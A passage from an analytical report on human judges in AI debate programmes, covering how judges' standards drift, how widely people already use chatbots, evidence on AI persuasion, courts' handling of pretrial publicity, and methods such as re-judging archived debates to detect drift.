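The 30 in the formula is error that practice cannot remove. A beginner's error is up to 10 points higher, and about 63% of that excess disappears over her first 15 debates. Drift adds 0.05 points per debate, and it counts as error because the formula measures her verdicts against her original standards.

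The beginner's extra error adds up to about 150 percentage points over her whole term (10 × 15), or one and a half wrong verdicts. She makes those mistakes however long she stays, so a longer term spreads them over more debates. For a term of *n* debates that is well beyond the learning period, the average error is roughly

30 + 150/n + 0.025n

The average error is lowest when the two changing parts are equal, which happens when *n* is the square root of 6,000, or about 77. The exact calculation, which allows for learning that is not quite finished, gives about 76 debates and an average error of 33.9%. At 20 debates a month, 76 debates take a little under four months.

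| Debates per term | Average error, learning and drift as above | Average error, drift ten times slower | Average error, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 40.3% |
| 40 | 34.5% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| 76 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 41.9% |
| 120 | 34.2% | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| 245 | 36.7% | 31.2% | 46.1% |

When drift is ten times slower, the best term is about 245 debates, or roughly a year. This is only about three times as long as before because the best term depends on the square root of the drift rate. In the last column, judges drift at the original rate and never improve on a beginner's 40%, so error only rises and the best term is the shortest that organisers can manage.

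With the original numbers, any term between about 45 and 125 debates comes within half a percentage point of the lowest possible error, so recruitment costs can decide the length. For the pool of 200, terms of 76 debates would require about 630 recruits a year. Six-month terms would require 400 but add 0.4 points of error. The formula doesn't make sense for terms of several years, because it would put the error at the 720th debate at 66%.

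Judges who learn slowly are only slightly more accurate than judges who don't learn at all. If the beginner's excess error took 150 debates to shrink by 63%, instead of 15, the best term for a judge would be about 66 debates, with an average error of 39.7%, compared with 40% for a complete beginner. The improvement would be this small because judges would drift almost as fast as they learned.

The peer-review results are closest to the last column of the table, with a slow decline and little sign of learning. Judges who find out the right answer after each debate have a better chance of resembling the other two. On questions like the flood, where nobody can tell them the answer, judges might drift without learning, unless they bring skills from questions with known answers. This suggests that judges should serve shorter terms on questions of value than on questions of fact.

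Organisers could measure the learning part of the formula by copying Meta's hidden tests. If two of each judge's 20 debates a month had known answers, a pool of 200 judges on six-month terms would produce about 800 test verdicts a year from judges in their first month and 4,000 from judges in later months. That should be enough to detect a gap of five or six points, the gap the formula predicts if learning takes 15 debates. Organisers would learn much less about drift from these tests, because a judge who has stopped caring about anything without a price can still answer a factual question, such as who stole a necklace.

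## How exposed are new recruits already?

About half of American adults do not use AI chatbots, so a programme that recruits in the United States can find many people who have had little direct contact with AI arguments. But these people tend to be older and poorer than chatbot users, and some read AI-written summaries when they search the web. How much prior exposure matters depends on how everyday use affects people's standards for judging arguments, which is much harder to measure than the number of chatbot users.

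### How many people use AI

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 49% said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24% said they used one every day. In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 33% said they used chatbots. If a programme recruited 400 Americans a year who matched the adult population, about 196 would be chatbot users, including 96 daily users.

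Use is lower in much of Europe. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey. National figures ranged from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru (2026) report a similar figure, just over a third, for the 38 OECD countries.

The worldwide share is smaller still. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point in three months, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the richer countries of the global North and 16.2% in the global South. Microsoft starts from anonymised usage data and adjusts for factors such as internet access and device market shares, according to the Finnish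 technology site ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The estimate does not yet cover every new AI service, and Microsoft expects China's figure in particular to rise when it does.

Microsoft's estimates are well below what people report in surveys. The table's US estimate comes from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) and covers the quarter in which Pew ran its survey.

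| Country | Share who say they use AI | Microsoft's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% (2025) | 49.4% |
| United States | 49% (February 2026) | 31.3% |
| Denmark | 48% (2025) | 32.4% |
| Finland | 46% (2025) | 30.6% |

The European surveys are older than Microsoft's estimates and include people up to 74, so if anything they should give lower figures. Some people may overstate their use, and Pew's figure includes occasional chatbot users. But Microsoft probably misses some users, so 18.8% is probably an underestimate. Even if the true figure were twice as high, most working-age people would still be non-users.

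### Advice, news and politics

In Pew's survey, 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. The use of AI for health questions seems to be growing quickly. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 29% of adults used AI for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in 2024.

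Fewer people ask chatbots about politics, though the figure depends heavily on what the survey asks. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) had found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information. In *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which suggests that up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

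Use of chatbots for news is also small but growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people used them this way each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called AI their main source. The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

A recruit can pick up a chatbot's standards without discussing politics with it. Someone who asks whether to repair an old car or replace it will probably get a comparison of costs, which is reasonable for a car. After many such answers, she might judge a proposed flood wall the same way. The share of recruits who ask chatbots about elections therefore understates the exposure that matters for debate, but the share who use chatbots at all overstates it, because many requests, such as editing a photograph, involve no argument.

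The Reuters Institute found that about a third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess whether a source is reliable, which is part of a debate judge's job. If new recruits have adopted a chatbot's tests of reliability, they will bring those tests to their first debate.

In other cases the user sets the standard. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it which issues mattered to him, and it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects the way people see the world, told NPR that a chatbot might still select information that favours the way a voter already leans. The voter would then become more confident without learning much.

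### Who is still unexposed

Age makes the largest difference. In Pew's survey, 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those in their 30s and 40s, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 or older. The gap is wider in the EU, where 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74.

Chatbot use also rises with income and education. Among Americans, 66% of people with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. In the EU, the figures were 49% for people with a high level of formal education and 22% for those with little or none. Republicans and Democrats used chatbots at almost exactly the same rate, so a pool of American non-users need not lean towards either party.

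A pool of recruits who did not use chatbots would lean towards older people. Suppose a programme interviewed 100 Americans from each of Pew's four age groups and kept only the non-users. It would keep about 208 people, of whom 37% would be 65 or older and 16% under 30. If these people judged the flood question differently from other recruits, age could explain the difference as easily as exposure to AI could.

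Non-users also differ in their attitudes to AI. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many others were worried about privacy or accuracy. In the Reuters Institute's data, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may have made people trust them, or people who already trusted them may have been more willing to start. The same uncertainty about cause applies to any comparison of users' and non-users' standards.

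People who avoid chatbots may still read AI-written text. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, 30% did not and 10% were unsure. So at most 40% avoid both chatbots and summaries, and the true share could be well below 30%, since some people who skip the summaries use chatbots. A summary of a few sentences exposes people to much less AI text than a conversation does, but they see it without having decided to consult an AI.

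Many people who don't use chatbots may not start soon. About seven in ten of them said they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, while 16% said it was somewhat likely and 5% highly likely. If exactly those 21% started, the share of users would rise from 49% to about 60%. But people predict their own habits poorly, and the share had just risen by 16 points in less than two years.

### Recruits who use AI at work

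A recruit may also be used to handing work to a chatbot, and might then submit its verdict on a debate instead of her own. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed American adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Eurostat found that more than half of generative AI users aged 25 to 64 used it for work.

If debate judges behaved like other employees, about 76 in a pool of 200 would sometimes ask a chatbot for help. The real number could be much lower, because many employers allow or encourage AI, while a debate programme would presumably forbid it. It could also be higher, because judging consists of reading long arguments and summarising them, which chatbots do in seconds. Organisers would learn little by asking judges, because those who broke the rule would have good reason to deny it.

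### Reaching people and persuading them

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers make sure everyone receives the message.

Two experiments, with 10,417 participants in total, tested how persuasive AI models are. In the first, some people chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, which also covered transgender rights and the minimum wage, a newer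 model was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

Few people would meet such a chatbot outside an experiment. If the 8% of American adults who used chatbots for election information had all talked to one that argued this well for the tuition policy, national support would have risen by only about one point. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaign methods, but the ordinary methods can currently reach far more people. The researchers expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

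S, the shift across society, could be small while P, the drift from judging, is large, because most people can choose whether to discuss a question with an AI, and most don't. A debate programme pays everyone in its pool of judges to read AI arguments every day.

The comparison with adverts also affects what counts as a shift, because without AI-generated arguments people would still have been influenced by television, newspapers and relatives. If a voter asks a chatbot about her ballot instead of watching a campaign video that would have moved her just as far in the same direction, the conversation adds nothing to S.

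### What ordinary conversations do to opinions

A chatbot told to argue one side is a poor model of everyday use. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closer by having 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models, each acting as a discussion partner rather than an advocate. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, so the researchers could see how much opinions changed without any discussion of the proposals.

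They compared the results with earlier *deliberative polls* on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then survey them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think given the time and information to consider a question properly.

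Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people talked to the models. The link was statistically significant for both the general political questions and those about chatbots, but absent among people who had talked about travel. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of people who discussed the proposals said their views had changed.

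This is moderately good news for a debate programme. If a judge's values ought to change when she has better information and more time to think, then part of S may be an improvement, and it would be a mistake to treat the original standard, B, as the ideal. But Hewitt and colleagues caution that a model might move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll for different reasons. They also measured support for particular policies, and a judge could come to support a sensible energy policy while learning to consider only its price.

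The experiment gives little sign that people's views became more alike. The spread of opinions on each proposal grew by about 0.1 points on a 0–10 scale, though this might be chance, because the difference from the travel group was not quite statistically significant. In the deliberative polls, the spread shrank by 0.13 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in those polls, but it did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

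The result does not contradict the narrowing that Qiu and colleagues found in messages to GPT models, because the two studies measured different things. Some users paste chatbot-written text into their messages, whereas Hewitt's participants gave their own ratings of the proposals. Similarly, a recruit whose application letter sounds like a chatbot may have asked one to write it, in which case the letter is little evidence of her standards. Another recruit may write every word herself and still have absorbed a great deal from chatbots. A rising share of AI-written text is therefore weak evidence that people have changed.

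AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that about one in eight British voters had used chatbots for information around a general election, and found little evidence that doing so made people less informed. A judge can be better informed and still have shifted standards, but the two effects call for different responses, because organisers would presumably want to keep the knowledge.

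### How large the shift could be

None of these studies measures S. Hewitt and colleagues report that a typical participant's answers changed by 0.94 points out of 10 on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These figures include changes in both directions and the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice, so the average net shift was smaller.

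The figures on use make some values of S more plausible than others. For the average American to move 8 points on the price scale, as in the earlier example, chatbot users would have to move about 16 points if non-users did not move. If only daily users moved, they would have to move 33 points.

S is lower under the earlier assumption that two conversations a day for three years move a person about 11 points. If all daily users had moved that far and nobody else had moved, S would be about 2.6 points across American adults and nearly 4 among adults under 50, a third of whom use chatbots daily. The effect of each conversation is made up, so S could easily be close to zero. But at these values, S would be about as large as the 3 points of drift that six-month terms allow, and comparing new judges with experienced ones would miss nearly half of the total shift.

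An average of 2.6 points would also hide a large difference between recruits. About a quarter would already have moved 11 points when they arrived, and the rest would not have moved. Organisers could still use the unexposed majority for comparison if they could identify them.

If chatbots mostly reinforce people's existing leanings, as Batista fears, supporters and opponents of a flood wall would move apart and the average opinion would barely change. The average would shift if chatbots instead pushed everyone in one direction. Hewitt's results show average opinions moving on particular proposals, perhaps with a little more disagreement.

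The six models came from six companies but had very similar effects on participants' opinions of those proposals, so the effects did not cancel out. This was true even though participants liked some of the models much more than others. ChatGPT's popularity also makes cancelling less likely. 44% of American adults use it and only 49% use any chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT at least some of the time.

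The direction may still vary by country and subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In these experiments, a Google model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The model's influence differed significantly between countries and between subjects, so an estimate of S from American recruits might be wrong for Indian ones.

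The evidence therefore suggests that views on some policy questions are moving in a common direction, at least among Americans who discuss those questions with a chatbot. It does not show that society is moving towards a single standard of argument. Whether people are becoming readier to dismiss anything that has no monetary price depends partly on whether popular chatbots argue that way. Organisers could check this by asking the chatbots the flood question.

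## Can an exposed judge still judge fairly?

If a programme cannot find enough unexposed recruits, or cannot tell who they are, it will have to use people who have already heard AI arguments. American courts have a similar problem when almost everyone near a crime has read about it. They allow a juror to know about the case, and even to have an opinion, as long as she can put it aside and decide on the evidence. Courts find it hard to check whether jurors can do this. It would be harder still in a debate about values, where the argument a judge heard beforehand may have been a good one.

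### What courts ask of jurors

The rule appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Leslie Irvin stood trial for one of six murders around Evansville, Indiana, after the prosecutor and police had announced that he had confessed to all six. Newspapers that reported this and his earlier convictions reached about 95% of homes in the county where he was tried. The trial court questioned 430 potential jurors and dismissed 268 for having fixed opinions about his guilt. Eight of the 12 jurors thought he was guilty, but all eight said they could still be impartial.

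The Supreme Court said that excluding everyone with a preconceived notion would set "an impossible standard". A juror qualifies if he can "lay aside his impression or opinion" and decide on the evidence from the courtroom. The Court nevertheless threw out Irvin's conviction. So many people had admitted prejudice that it gave little weight to the jurors' promises to be fair. One juror had remarked that "you can't forget what you hear and see." The Court also suspected that people often declare themselves fair because they have to answer in front of others.

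In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted jurors' promises to be impartial as sufficient. Jeffrey Skilling had been chief executive of Enron, whose collapse put thousands of people out of work, and he stood trial in Houston, where the company had its headquarters. The judge sent 400 potential jurors a 77-question form, based largely on questions from Skilling's lawyers. The two sides agreed to exclude everyone who said an existing opinion would stop them from being impartial. The judge then questioned others individually, and the whole selection hearing took about five hours.

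The Supreme Court gave four reasons for not presuming that the jury was prejudiced. The Houston area had more than 4.5 million eligible jurors, the news coverage contained no confession, four years had passed since the bankruptcy, and the jury acquitted Skilling on 9 of 28 counts. The Court also noted that 14 of the 16 jurors and alternates said they had paid little attention to news about Enron. The case therefore shows that a court can find lightly exposed people in a large city, but it doesn't show that heavily exposed people can judge fairly. A debate programme could do the same only while it had enough lightly exposed people to recruit.

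The acquittals would also be less reassuring in a debate programme. A jury that has made up its mind against a defendant will tend to convict on everything, so a mixed verdict is evidence of fairness. But a debate judge who dismisses anything without a price could still split her verdicts evenly between two debaters if both argue from prices.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022) dealt with what courts must ask potential jurors about media coverage of a case. Dzhokhar Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people and wounding hundreds. The trial court called 1,373 potential jurors, cut them to 256 with a 100-question form, and questioned those people for three weeks to find 12 jurors. But the judge refused to ask them all what facts they had learned from the media. He thought the answers would be unmanageable, and that the question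 put "the wrong emphasis" on what jurors knew instead of whether they were biased.

An appeals court held that the judge should have asked. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, but the dissenters objected on a separate issue and did not address publicity, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. Tsarnaev did not contest his guilt, so the jury's main decision was whether to sentence him to death. His case is the closest of the three to the flood question because the facts inform such a decision without settling it.

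A debate programme that followed this approach would ask whether a recruit's conversations with chatbots had biased her, and would not have to trace every one. A court knows roughly what bias to look for, since it can ask whether a juror already thinks the defendant is guilty. Debate organisers would have to ask whether a recruit's standard of judgment had changed, which she may not know herself.

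### How well jurors set publicity aside

Jurors seem to be worse at ignoring pretrial publicity than they think. Kerr (1994) observes in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* that people who say publicity rarely affects trials mostly rely on personal experience and anecdote, while systematic research shows that it can bias verdicts. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) reports that many jurors still believe they can ignore what they have read, and many judges believe they can correct the bias of those jurors, but both are typically wrong.

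Researchers often cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay, Besirevic, Fulero and Jimenez-Lorente for the size of pretrial publicity's effect, as The Jury Expert (2014) does in its review. Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty. If half of all participants had seen the publicity and half of all participants had convicted, a correlation of that size would mean that 58% of the exposed group convicted, compared with 42% of the others. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a later analysis of 98 effects, found that publicity favouring the defendant made people less likely to see him as guilty. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime, the medium and the delay before people gave their verdicts, among other things.

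Experiments with whole juries can produce larger gaps. Ruva and Coy, in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, had 495 people form 96 mock juries to decide a real case in which a babysitter was accused of murdering a baby. No jury convicted when all its jurors had read articles critical of the prosecution, but 38% did, according to the University of South Florida, when all had read articles critical of the defendant.

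Those two figures cannot show which articles moved people. In a 2016 study, Jon Bruschke, a communications researcher who thinks his field greatly overstates the effect of publicity, found that positive publicity had an effect and negative publicity did not, according to Newswise's *What's the impact of pretrial publicity for high profile cases*. People who had read negative coverage still convicted more often than people who had read positive coverage. Someone who compared only those two groups might have wrongly blamed the negative coverage, because finding the mistake requires comparing both with an unexposed group.

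According to Cal State Fullerton's *Pretrial Publicity Effect Is Limited*, Bruschke also argues that people forget most of what they read about a case, and that publicity mainly affects the length of sentences. Even if he is right, this is only partly reassuring for debate. Sentencing involves deciding how much punishment someone deserves, which is closer to a question of value than deciding guilt is.

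Publicity can also change how jurors understand the evidence. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough had people read articles for or against a defendant, or unrelated ones, and watch a recorded murder trial a week later. Both kinds of publicity affected verdicts and predecisional distortion, the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit the side one already favours. A juror who does this can sincerely believe she decided on the evidence alone.

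### Whether the courts' remedies would work for debate

*Questioning* is the easiest remedy to copy, though it requires many candidates. Only about 19% of the people called for Tsarnaev's trial remained after the written form. At that rate, a debate programme needing 400 recruits a year would have to screen about 2,100 people. Asking them whether they can be fair would achieve little. Temple Law's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019), a commentary on Ruva and Coy's experiment, concludes that such questions have limited value.

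Debate organisers have one advantage over courts, because they can see how a recruit judges debates before they hire her. They could give her pairs of debates in which the losing side's best argument has a price in one version and not in the other, and see whether her verdict changes. They would still have to decide how much of a change is too much.

*Moving the trial* works only if the publicity hasn't reached the new place. Indiana moved Irvin's trial, but only to the neighbouring county, where people had read the same newspapers. The equivalent for debate is to recruit judges where few people use chatbots, such as in Romania. But judges from another country may value old streets more or less than local people do, for reasons unrelated to AI, whereas a jury in another county applies much the same law to the same evidence. A debate programme also needs hundreds of suitable people every year,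 from a place where chatbot use stays low, while a trial needs 12 people once.

*Delay* works only if exposure stops and its effects fade. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the jury that had convicted Jon Yount of murder at a second trial, four years after his first. According to the Court's later opinion in Skilling's case, 77% of potential jurors had said they would bring an opinion into the jury box, but the Court thought time had calmed the community. Newspapers move on to other crimes, but people who use chatbots usually keep using them. A programme could ask recruits to avoid chatbots for two months before starting, which would help if everyday influence fades as quickly as most of the political persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

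Steblay and colleagues found larger effects of pretrial publicity in studies that left more time between the publicity and the verdict. Those studies differed in other ways, so the delay may not be the cause. Delay could increase the effect if people remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a newspaper. Ruva and McEvoy tested for this confusion in *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making* by asking mock jurors whether particular information had come from the trial or from news articles they had read five days earlier.

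Debate organisers could ask a judge where she heard each argument behind her verdict. If she credits a debater with an argument that neither side made, she probably knew it before the debate. The test would miss a change in how much she cares about price, because she would not remember that as something she had heard.

Instructions to disregard publicity are easy to give, but Temple Law considers them no more effective than asking jurors whether they can be fair. A more elaborate measure also failed in *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), in which 330 students read articles about a murder case or unrelated articles, then watched the trial about nine days later. Before the trial, some saw a video that a federal court had made to reduce jurors' unconscious biases. Students who had read about the case convicted more often, and the video did not reduce the difference. The video was not designed to counter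 publicity, so one that was might work better.

A debate judge can try to ignore a rumour about what the flood wall would cost if the organisers tell her to. But if they tell her to ignore her standards, she has no way to weigh the cost against the residents' attachment to their streets. They could instead warn her that she may favour arguments about price, but she would not know how far to correct for it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the people who spotted biased rhetoric resisted it without becoming more accurate.

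Courts also hope that jurors will correct one another's biases when they deliberate. Palo Alto University's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* summarises an experiment by Ruva and Guenther in which 648 mock jurors deliberated either in groups that had read the same kind of coverage or in mixed groups. Bias spread to jurors who had not seen the publicity, although the mixed juries were less biased overall. Mixed panels of exposed and unexposed debate judges might similarly reach better verdicts, but the unexposed judges would no longer be fresh afterwards.

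### When the exposure is an argument

A court can tell jurors to ignore everything they heard outside the courtroom, even if it is true. Irvin's reported confession may have been genuine, but his lawyers could not use cross-examination to test what jurors had read in the newspapers. Jurors lose little by ignoring such reports, because the prosecutor can present any admissible evidence at the trial, where the defence can answer it.

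Debates about values have no such line between evidence and publicity. Suppose two recruits have each moved 8 points towards dismissing whatever has no price. The first discussed the flood question with a chatbot, which pointed out that children growing up in a new district would become attached to it too. She decided that attachment was a weaker reason to save the old streets than she had thought. The second had read so many answers organised around cost that he no longer thought to consider attachment.

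The two recruits have the same score, although the first may have learned something and the second seems to have lost something. Rejecting both would exclude someone for having thought about the question. Telling the first to set her new view aside would also be odd, because she would be free to accept the same argument about children if a debater made it tomorrow.

Judges can also improve in one way while getting worse in another. The argument about children is a reason to give attachment less weight, but it does not justify ignoring an elderly resident who would not live long enough to feel at home anywhere else. A judge who accepts the argument and then stops thinking about such residents has learned something but overgeneralised from it.

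### Telling learning from corruption

In 1807 Chief Justice John Marshall suggested a test that the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted in Irvin's case. Light impressions that would yield to testimony do not disqualify a juror, but strong ones that "close the mind" against it do. To apply this test to debate, organisers would give the judge a strong argument for the residents' attachment and see whether it could still change her verdict. This would catch a judge whom nothing could persuade. But it could also reject a judge for a conviction that ought to be hard to change, such as the belief that a city should not drown its poorest residents to save money, and it would pass a judge who agreed with whatever she read last.

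A more demanding test is whether the judge would endorse the change after hearing the best argument against it. Organisers would show an experienced judge her first verdicts next to her recent ones, explain how they differ, and make the strongest case for her old standard. If she were dismayed, that would be good evidence that something had gone wrong.

Her approval would tell the organisers much less, because she would judge the reply by her new standard. If she now sees attachment as mere sentiment, the best defence of it will sound sentimental to her. If an AI system trained in the same debates writes that defence, it may also leave out the consideration that both debaters ignore. The organisers have no early verdicts to show in the case of a recruit whose standard changed before she applied.

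Before a judge's first debate, organisers could ask her what kinds of influence she would welcome, so that they don't have to rely on her view after she has changed. She might welcome being changed by new facts or by arguments she had not considered, but not by repetition or flattery. Organisers could then use her answer to help decide which changes count as learning. This is difficult when a change has several causes. After 120 debates, neither she nor the organisers may be able to tell whether an argument persuaded her because it was good or because she had seen it 40 times.

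An experiment can separate those causes better than a judge's memory can. One group could read a plainly worded argument for ignoring unpriced considerations once, along with a good reply. A second group could read 50 answers that assume the same view without defending it. If only the second group changed its view, repetition would be a more likely cause than the argument, though some good arguments take time to persuade people. The first group could also be misled by a sound but incomplete argument if the reply left out something important.

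Another experiment would test whether people's views depend on which AI system they used. Organisers could take recruits who all start near 50 on the price scale and randomly assign each to a chatbot that emphasises price or one that emphasises attachment. If the first group ended at 58 and the second at 42, the choice of chatbot would have determined the direction of the change. That would be a reason to distrust both shifts, but it wouldn't prove corruption, because each chatbot might have offered good arguments that the other left out.

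To check for that, the organisers could have the two groups swap chatbots. If the groups still disagreed after hearing both sides, the order in which they heard the arguments would have mattered more than it should. If both settled at 55, that would be better evidence of learning, because people who started with different influences would have reached the same view. But they would also agree if both chatbots had left out the same consideration, such as what the district means to people who have moved away.

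## What could replace an unexposed baseline?

Swapping chatbots between two groups of recruits can show where the chatbots differ, but not how far both have moved people from the views they would otherwise hold. To measure that, organisers need a record of the original standard or a substitute for one. Comparing new judges with experienced ones provides neither, and the US government's employment survey, which has made that kind of comparison for decades, shows why.

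### What a rotating survey panel can detect

The Current Population Survey, which produces the official US unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months in a row, stops for eight months, and then interviews it for four more. Every month's sample therefore contains eight groups, from households on their first interview to households on their eighth. Each group should represent the same population, so all eight should give the same unemployment rate, apart from chance differences.

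From July 2001 to December 2020, the unemployment rate averaged 6.7% in first interviews and 5.8% in eighth interviews. The share of people working or looking for work was also lower in eighth interviews, at 64.0% compared with 65.7%. Statisticians call these differences *rotation group bias*. All eight groups answer in the same month, so the cause must lie in how the survey works, not in the economy.

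In *The evolution of rotation group bias*, Krueger, Mas and Niu found that the gap in unemployment rates had grown over time and had jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994. They think a likely cause is that more people were failing to respond. If unemployed people are the most likely to stop answering, later interviews will show less unemployment even if nobody changes an answer. In the same way, if judges who care about old streets get tired of the debates and quit, the remaining judges will seem to have drifted towards price. Organisers could check for this by comparing each remaining judge with her own first verdicts.

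The survey comparison cannot show whether 6.7% or 5.8% is closer to the truth, or detect anything that affects all eight groups equally. If Americans stopped thinking of browsing job adverts on a phone as looking for work, reported unemployment would fall by the same amount in first and eighth interviews, and the gap would stay at 0.9 points. A shift across society, S in the earlier formula, would likewise leave the gap between new and experienced judges unchanged.

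### Re-judging old debates

School testing has a better method, which is to give current scorers a batch of answers from an earlier year and compare the new scores with the old ones. NCES, the federal agency responsible for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, does this because the test compares American pupils' results across years, and stricter marking could look like a decline in what pupils know. In 2022, 128 people scored about two million written mathematics answers for the test, or some 16,000 each. The two scorings can be years apart, and NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again in 2020.

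A debate programme could store debates with their first verdicts and ask later judges to decide them again. The arguments would be identical, so any change in the verdicts would have to come from the judges or from events since then. This can detect a society-wide shift, but only one that happened after the archive began.

For simple questions, NCES wants agreement between new and old scores to be within 8 percent of the rate at which two scorers agreed with each other in the original year. If the original scorers agreed 90% of the time, current scorers should match the old scores at least about 82% of the time. A debate programme would need a stricter test that counts the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose pairs of judges in 2026 agreed on 90 of 100 debates, and their disagreements went equally in both directions. If judges in 2029 match 85 of the old verdicts, they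 would pass the NCES test even if all 15 changes favour the side that argued from prices.

The choice of debates can also create a false appearance of drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows this for test scores. Suppose the side arguing from prices wins 80% of debates. A second judge agrees with the verdict in 90% of the debates that side won, but in only 60% of those it lost, because more of those verdicts were flukes. These figures are consistent with no drift, since the price side would still win 80% of all debates under the second judge. But if the organisers archive 50 wins and 50 losses for the price side, the second judge will give it 45 of the wins and 20 of the losses. Its wins will appear to rise from 50 to 65, although nobody's standards have changed.

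A random sample of debates avoids this problem. So does collecting a second set of verdicts in the original year, because that set would also show 65 wins and the organisers could compare later verdicts with it. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, comparisons with original second scores rarely gave false alarms, however the researchers had selected the answers. The simulations used batches of 50 to 1,000 answers. Large shifts in scoring were easy to detect, but detecting smaller ones often took more than 50 answers.

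Changes in procedure can also make the comparison unreliable. For difficult questions in the 2002 national writing test, scorers often discussed answers in pairs or groups, while in 2007 everyone scored alone. NCES says this is the main reason the agreement figures for the two years differ significantly. Debate judges who could talk to one another in 2026 would be a poor baseline for judges who work alone in 2029.

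Later judges also should not know which debates are old. Organisers could hide them among new ones, as Meta does with its test conversations. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes the same method for exams. Old debates would be easy to hide at first, but harder once the debaters' style had changed.

Results from school testing suggest drift can be small. Measurement Incorporated, a scoring company, summarises a study in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But test scorers follow detailed guides, which debate judges would not have for questions of value. The result also shows that opposite changes can cancel out in a total. A judge might come to demand better evidence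 while caring less about residents' attachment. A count of winners could miss both changes, so organisers would also need her reasons.

### An example with 100 debates

Suppose a programme archives 100 debates in 2026. In each, one side argues from prices and the other from residents' attachment to their streets. New judges that year choose the price side in 50 of them. In 2029, the programme shows the same debates to new recruits and to judges who have served for six months.

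| What happened | New judges, 2026 | New judges, 2029 | Experienced judges, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society moved, and judging added more | 50 | 58 | 61 |
| Only judging changed people | 50 | 50 | 53 |
| Only society moved | 50 | 61 | 61 |
| Society moved, and judging reversed it | 50 | 58 | 50 |

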